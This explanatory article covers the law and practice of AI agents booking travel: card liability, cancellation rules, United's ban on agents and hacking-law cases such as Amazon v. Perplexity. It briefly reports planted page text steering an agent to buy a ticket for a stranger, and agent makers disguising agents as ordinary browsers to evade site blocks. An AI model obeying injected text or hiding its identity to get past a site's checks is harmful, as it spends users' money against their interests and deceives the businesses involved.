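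People who lend their card can therefore be liable for more than they agreed to. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder gave his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The cardholder had also written to American Express asking it to keep the account's total below $1,000. An Alabama appeals court held that the $50 limit didn't apply because he had voluntarily let the associate use the card.

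A traveller does something similar by giving an agent access to a saved card and typing "spend up to $600" into a chat. The airline and the bank can't see the limit. Unlike the associate, the agent isn't a person, so a bank might say that only the cardholder used the card. That would leave the traveller worse off than lending the card to a friend, which seems odd. US courts don't appear to have decided how the definition applies to AI agents.

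The traveller has a better argument if planted text made the agent buy a ticket for a stranger, because the attacker had no authority and the traveller got nothing from the purchase. The bank could reply that the payment came through a login the traveller had set up. This question also seems undecided.

Debit cards can be riskier. Under the official interpretation of the federal rules, a consumer who gives someone a card and permission to use it is fully liable for transactions that exceed that permission, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transactions. Its examples are a family member and a co-worker, so it is also uncertain whether this applies to software.

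Credit card holders have a separate right to dispute billing errors, normally within 60 days of the first statement containing the error. It covers charges for the wrong amount and for goods or services that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. If the traveller approved $420 and the airline charged $455, a signed record would be useful evidence. But if the airline delivers the May 17 ticket that the agent ordered, it has done what it agreed to do. ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, and Constantin gives a defective item as an example. Those protections won't necessarily cover a valid ticket that the user didn't want.

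### Cancelling within 24 hours

If an agent books the wrong flight, cancelling is often much easier than arguing about liability. US Department of Transportation rules require airlines either to hold a reservation at the quoted fare without payment for at least 24 hours, or to let the customer cancel it without penalty within that time. Many airlines offer the free cancellation, which applies whatever the reason, so the traveller wouldn't have to prove that the agent made a mistake.

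The rule has conditions that an agent can easily miss. The traveller must book at least seven days before departure. The rule covers US and foreign airlines on flights to, from or within the United States, including Chicago to Lisbon, but the airline doesn't have to apply it to tickets bought through a travel agency. Some agencies offer their own free cancellation, so if Comet books through Expedia, for example, the traveller needs to check Expedia's terms. It is less clear whether the airline must apply the rule to a sale like Travelport's, where an AI travel agent finds the ticket but the airline is the merchant.

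The 24 hours start when the agent makes the reservation, even if the traveller notices a mistake later. If the agent buys a ticket overnight and reports it the next evening, most of that time has passed. The agent should send the dates and the cancellation deadline as soon as it books.

Free cancellation also makes a confirmation worth less. In the earlier example of a non-refundable $420 fare, asking saved $10.08 on average. If the airline instead offers free cancellation and the traveller has an 80% chance of spotting the error in time anyway, the expected loss from a wrong ticket falls from $420 to $84, and asking saves about $2.02. That is still more than the $1 cost of the interruption. The saving would be smaller if people would miss the same errors in the email as on the payment screen.

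The rule doesn't cover hotels. The traveller could cancel the flight free of charge the morning after booking and still owe the full price of three nights in Lisbon. This is another reason for an agent to book a refundable room, even at a slightly higher rate, if the traveller hasn't yet checked the whole trip.

### Payments and cancellation in Europe

European payment law already includes something like the exact matching in AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and its technical rules, a bank must generally authenticate a customer who makes an electronic payment. For remote payments, the authentication code must be specific to the amount and the payee, and it becomes invalid if either changes. A traveller who had approved €420 would normally have to authenticate again before paying €455.

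A standing budget for flights is harder to fit into these rules, because the traveller approves it before the amount or the airline is known. The rules also exempt some payments, including some small ones and those to payees the customer has marked as trusted, but these exemptions weren't designed for an agent that chooses the seller.

A customer's bank must generally refund an unauthorised payment. The customer may have to bear up to €50, or the whole loss if they acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent. Courts also don't appear to have decided whether giving an AI agent access to a payment account is grossly negligent. These refund rules don't bind the Chicago traveller's US bank, even when the hotel is in Portugal.

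European consumers have a 14-day right to withdraw from many online purchases, but it doesn't cover airline tickets or hotel rooms for specific dates. The UK has the same exceptions. Someone in London whose agent books the wrong nights in Lisbon therefore depends largely on the cancellation terms of the rate the agent chose.

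## Whether the airline or hotel site lets the agent in

A traveller can give an agent permission to book, a budget and a way to pay, but this does not oblige the airline to deal with the agent. The traveller can only authorise the use of things they control, such as their account, card and personal data. Airlines and hotels each decide who may use their websites and on what conditions, so an agent may be able to book the room but not the flight.

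### United's ban

On November 11, 2026, United Airlines announced that it was blocking AI agents it hasn't authorised. United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) says the restrictions apply to the airline's own platforms and to bookings through travel agencies and aggregators, so booking through Expedia, as Comet has done, wouldn't avoid them. Vasile (2026), in *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers*, called this the first such move by a US airline.

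United changed its contract of carriage on the same day. *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026) reproduces the new wording, which prohibits using an AI agent "to make, modify or service a Ticket" or to buy anything else from the airline. United Airlines' *Contract of Carriage Document* binds anyone who buys a ticket, so when an agent buys one, the purchase binds the traveller to this prohibition.

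Under United's contract, AI agents include AI-enabled browsers and any software that acts even semi-autonomously, "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". Confirming a booking before payment therefore doesn't exempt the passenger. The Travel Weekly reporter who watched Comet book a Southwest flight, and checked the details before it paid, would have broken the contract by doing the same on United's site.

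It is less clear whether agents may search for flights. The definition mentions agents that search, but the prohibition covers only tickets and purchases. *United Airlines bans third-party AI bots from booking flights* (Corry, 2026) reports that travellers can still use AI to search and compare, as long as a person completes the checkout and check-in. But *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* (Southern, 2026) reports that United's updated terms require written permission for AI agents and bar AI grounding, in which a model bases its answers on the airline's data. An agent that reads fares directly from United's site might break those terms even if the traveller buys the ticket personally.

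It is also unclear how the ban applies to auto browse, where Gemini fills in the booking and the user presses the buy button. Corry's summary suggests that a human checkout is enough to comply, but the contract could be read to ban the agent from filling in the booking at all. A cautious traveller would take the flight number from the agent and start the booking themselves.

Accounts differ on when the ban takes effect. Corry gives November 11, while EconoTimes' *United Plans New Limits on AI Agents Using Its Travel Services* (2026) reports that United didn't give a date. They may be describing different parts of the policy. The contract already contained the new wording on November 11. United's announcement gives no effective date and describes technical restrictions and changes to its distribution policies as still in progress. An agent might therefore get through United's checkout today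 and still break the contract.

Cross (2026) reports in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* that United also reserved the right to cancel any reservation that violates the ban. The announcement itself doesn't mention cancellation.

### Security, check-in and direct sales

United gives two main reasons for the ban. The first is that sharing a login with an outside assistant can expose sensitive information and lead to unintended purchases, account changes or use of miles. Geoffrey Fowler's egg purchase shows that unintended purchases do happen, and hiding the password from the model doesn't prevent them.

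The second reason is that automated actions could violate federal rules. At check-in, a person has to acknowledge that their bags don't contain banned substances such as explosives. An agent can't see into the suitcase, so if it ticks the box, nobody who knows its contents has made the declaration. This is a good reason to keep agents out of check-in, but it doesn't explain the ban on buying tickets, because the traveller could let an agent book the flight and then check in personally.

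Critics think United is also protecting its direct sales. Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026) quotes airline analyst Henry Harteveldt, who said United doesn't want another intermediary that could be more powerful than Google and the online travel agencies. He added that flight searches cost airlines money. An agent looking for the cheapest week to visit Lisbon might run dozens of searches and buy at most one ticket.

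An agent could also reduce the airline's sales of extras. A person who books on United's site sees offers of seats, bags and upgrades, and sometimes accepts one. An agent told to find the cheapest flight would decline them all. Aviation Week's *AI Airline Retailing* describes the wider concern that airlines could lose influence over pricing, extras and loyalty if agents control booking decisions.

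United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has made a similar argument. According to Cross, he said the airline wants to avoid a new intermediary between itself and its customers. The commercial motive is therefore well supported, but the security risks are still real. United also points out that banks and retailers have taken similar steps.

United's next steps should be better evidence of its priorities. The ban covers only "unauthorized" agents, so United can still allow sales it has agreed to, like the one Travelport demonstrated in November. Its stated reasons would look stronger if it approved any agent that met a published security standard, while the critics' explanation would look stronger if it approved only agents that send customers to its own app or pay for access.

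American Airlines requires service providers to have written permission to use its platforms. It can also deny a customer access if someone else makes a reservation for them that violates its terms.

### How a site recognises an agent

A ban in a contract has little practical effect unless the airline can tell that an agent is making the booking. Remote browsers are easier to spot because their traffic comes from data centres rather than home connections. Some also identify themselves. OpenAI's retired ChatGPT agent added a digital signature to its requests, so a website could verify their source and decide whether to admit them.

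An agent in the traveller's own browser is much harder to recognise. It uses the same internet address, cookies and software as the traveller. The site can look for unusual speed or patterns of movement, or show a puzzle meant to stop bots, but these checks can also block people.

Sites can easily block an agent that identifies itself, so agent companies have an incentive to disguise their agents as ordinary browsers, which may get more bookings done. Amazon accused Perplexity of doing this, alleging that its Comet browser presented itself to Amazon's site as Google Chrome.

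Blocking also affects how to interpret tests of agents' abilities. The consultancy Bain counted its booking tests as successful if the agent reached the payment page. That is a reasonable measure of whether an agent can operate a travel site, but it doesn't show whether the payment would succeed or the airline would honour the ticket. An agent that passes such a test on United's site could still make a booking that United can cancel.

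### From terms of use to hacking law

An airline or hotel that wants to keep agents out can start by forbidding automated booking in its website's terms of use. If the traveller or the agent's maker has agreed to those terms, breaking them may be a breach of contract. Southwest used this argument against Kiwi.com, an online travel agency that had been collecting its fare data and selling its tickets without permission. In 2021, a federal court in Texas ordered Kiwi.com to stop while the case continued.

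The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main US hacking law, is a more serious threat to an agent's maker. It covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" and obtains information from it. Some violations are crimes, and a company can also sue, usually by showing that it lost at least $5,000 within a year.

Breaking a website's terms of use doesn't by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), at least in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Otherwise, someone could commit a federal crime by breaking a rule they had never read. The website has a stronger case if it has told a particular company to stay out and the company keeps accessing the site.

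That happened in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a site that let people manage their contacts from several social networks. With its users' permission, it entered their Facebook accounts and, during a 2008 promotion, sent invitations to their friends. Facebook wrote to Power to demand that it stop, and blocked its internet address. Power switched to other addresses and continued.

The Ninth Circuit held that Power had violated the CFAA. Power could reasonably have thought that its users' permission was enough until it received the letter, but after that it also needed Facebook's. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and then arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw that person out even though the friend agreed to let them open the box.

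Applied to travel, the argument has four steps:

1. The airline's terms forbid unauthorised agents.
2. The airline tells the agent's maker to stop, or blocks it, which withdraws any permission the maker might have had.
3. The maker's agent enters a customer's account anyway.
4. The customer's consent can't replace the airline's, so the maker has accessed the airline's computers without authorisation.

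The third step assumes that the maker is the one entering the account. This was fairly clear in *Power Ventures*, because Power's own computers connected to Facebook, but it is less clear when an agent runs on the customer's computer.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit found that collecting information from pages anyone can view probably doesn't violate the CFAA, even after the website objects. Searching an airline's flights without logging in is therefore less risky under this law than logging in to an account to check miles. But the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, so a company can be liable for breach of contract even if it hasn't violated the CFAA.

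Proving the loss can be difficult too. In 2024, a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had violated the CFAA by getting another company to access Ryanair's website without permission. The judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair hadn't proved the required $5,000 in losses.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity under the same law in November 2025, objecting to Comet entering customers' Amazon accounts and shopping for them. A trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is undecided, barring Comet's assistant from shopping on Amazon for its users.

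On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking laws. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. That reasoning rejects the third step of the argument above. The court also considered the public interest and said an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

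Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet's tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon would normally have 90 days from that refusal, until about December 9, to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

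The ruling doesn't end the lawsuit, which continues in the trial court, as Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) noted in August. The Ninth Circuit was judging how likely Amazon was to win on the evidence so far, and more evidence could change the answer. The Ninth Circuit's decisions also don't bind federal courts in Chicago, which are under a different appeals court. If United sued an agent company there, the judge could treat the ruling as persuasive or decline to follow it.

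### Is the agent only the customer's tool?

PYMNTS's *A Court Just Decided Your AI Browser Isn't a Hacker* (2026) frames the question as whether a website's visitor is the person at the keyboard or the software doing the clicking. Perplexity argues that an assistant working for a logged-in customer has the same permissions as the customer. The customer has asked for the purchase and could make every click personally. People don't generally think a password manager or a screen reader needs separate permission from a website, although other companies make that software too.

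This view also fits the contract rules on automated purchases. If the law makes the traveller pay for a wrong ticket because the agent's clicks count as the traveller's own, it seems inconsistent to treat those clicks as a stranger's when the airline wants to keep the agent out.

The comparison with a password manager has limits, though. A password manager fills in a form when asked, while an agent chooses which pages to open and which buttons to press. The agent's maker can change how it behaves for every user overnight. Text planted on a page can also make the agent act against the customer's interests. A website that has to deal with the resulting disputes has some reason to treat the maker as more than a toolmaker.

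The argument is probably weaker for agents in remote browsers. Comet runs on the customer's own computer, but when a dot books a flight, a computer at OpenAI connects to the airline and holds the login. This is closer to how Power reached Facebook. US courts don't appear to have decided whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning covers this arrangement, so two agents that make the same Lisbon booking could have different legal positions.

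Even if the tool argument succeeds, it may not help the traveller much. It protects the agent's maker from a hacking claim by treating the traveller as the site's visitor, and the traveller accepted United's contract. The ruling also doesn't require any website to serve an agent. Rijo warns that no statute now lets retailers bar agent traffic, but an airline can still use technical measures to block an agent or cancel a booking under its contract.

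### The seller's own agent

An airline or hotel site can avoid the question of whether to let an agent in by providing one itself. Booking.com has had one, called Lola, since September 2026. Travellers who use a seller's own agent don't have to give their login to an outside company or worry that the site will block the agent. The agent can also work directly with the seller's systems, so it is less likely to misread a price or choose the wrong date in a calendar.

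The seller can also be held responsible for its agent's mistakes, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's.

But a seller has little reason to build an agent that recommends booking elsewhere. Booking.com earns commission from the hotels it lists, so it gains when the traveller books through its site and may gain more from some rooms than others. The traveller's own agent could compare Booking.com's price with the hotel's and recommend booking direct.

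Suppose a Lisbon hotel charges $450 for three nights on a booking site and $420 on its own. If the site earns 15% commission, it makes $67.50 when the traveller books there and nothing when they book direct. The site's agent could protect that income without lying, by answering "which of these rooms is cheapest?" from only the rooms the site sells. This incentive isn't evidence that Lola gives biased advice, but it is a good reason to check the price elsewhere.

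An agent the traveller brings can also have conflicts of interest, since its maker might take commission or have a partnership with a travel site, as in Comet's arrangement with Expedia. The traveller needs to know who pays each agent's maker as well as whose website the agent appears on.

It can also be hard to tell whom an agent legally acts for. Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* (2026), a law firm article, points out that one company may develop a travel bot, another may run it and a third may process the payments. The bot might be acting for the traveller, the booking platform, the hotel or more than one of these. The terms may say that it is only a tool and can't bind anyone. A hotel site's assistant may not owe any loyalty to the traveller chatting with it.

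A traveller could use their own agent to compare hotels across several sites, then use the seller's agent to ask about the chosen room and book it. This keeps the comparison independent, and the seller doesn't have to let an outside agent into its checkout, though its terms may still restrict the search.

### What the traveller risks

The mildest risk is that the site blocks the agent's session. United says it is restricting agents' access on its own platforms, and American reserves the right to deny access at any time. The traveller loses some time and may lose the fare if the price rises before they can finish the booking themselves. If the agent has already bought a non-refundable room, the traveller may also have to pay the new fare.

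A cancelled ticket would be much worse. A traveller who found out in May that their December booking was gone could face a much higher fare and still owe the hotel for three nights, and it is unclear whether United would refund the ticket. United reserves the right to cancel, but that isn't evidence that it has cancelled anyone's booking for this reason, and it may rarely be able to tell that an agent in the traveller's own browser made the booking.

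The traveller's airline account may also be at risk. Even before the ban, United's contract let it delete miles or end a customer's membership of its loyalty scheme, MileagePlus, for violating its ticket rules. United has added AI agents to its list of prohibited practices, so it could try to apply the same penalties for using one. A traveller with years of saved miles could lose more than the price of the Lisbon ticket.

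If an agent has booked a United flight with a mistake in it, the traveller shouldn't ask the agent to fix it, because the ban also covers changing a ticket. Travellers can cancel or correct the booking themselves, within 24 hours if the free cancellation rule applies.
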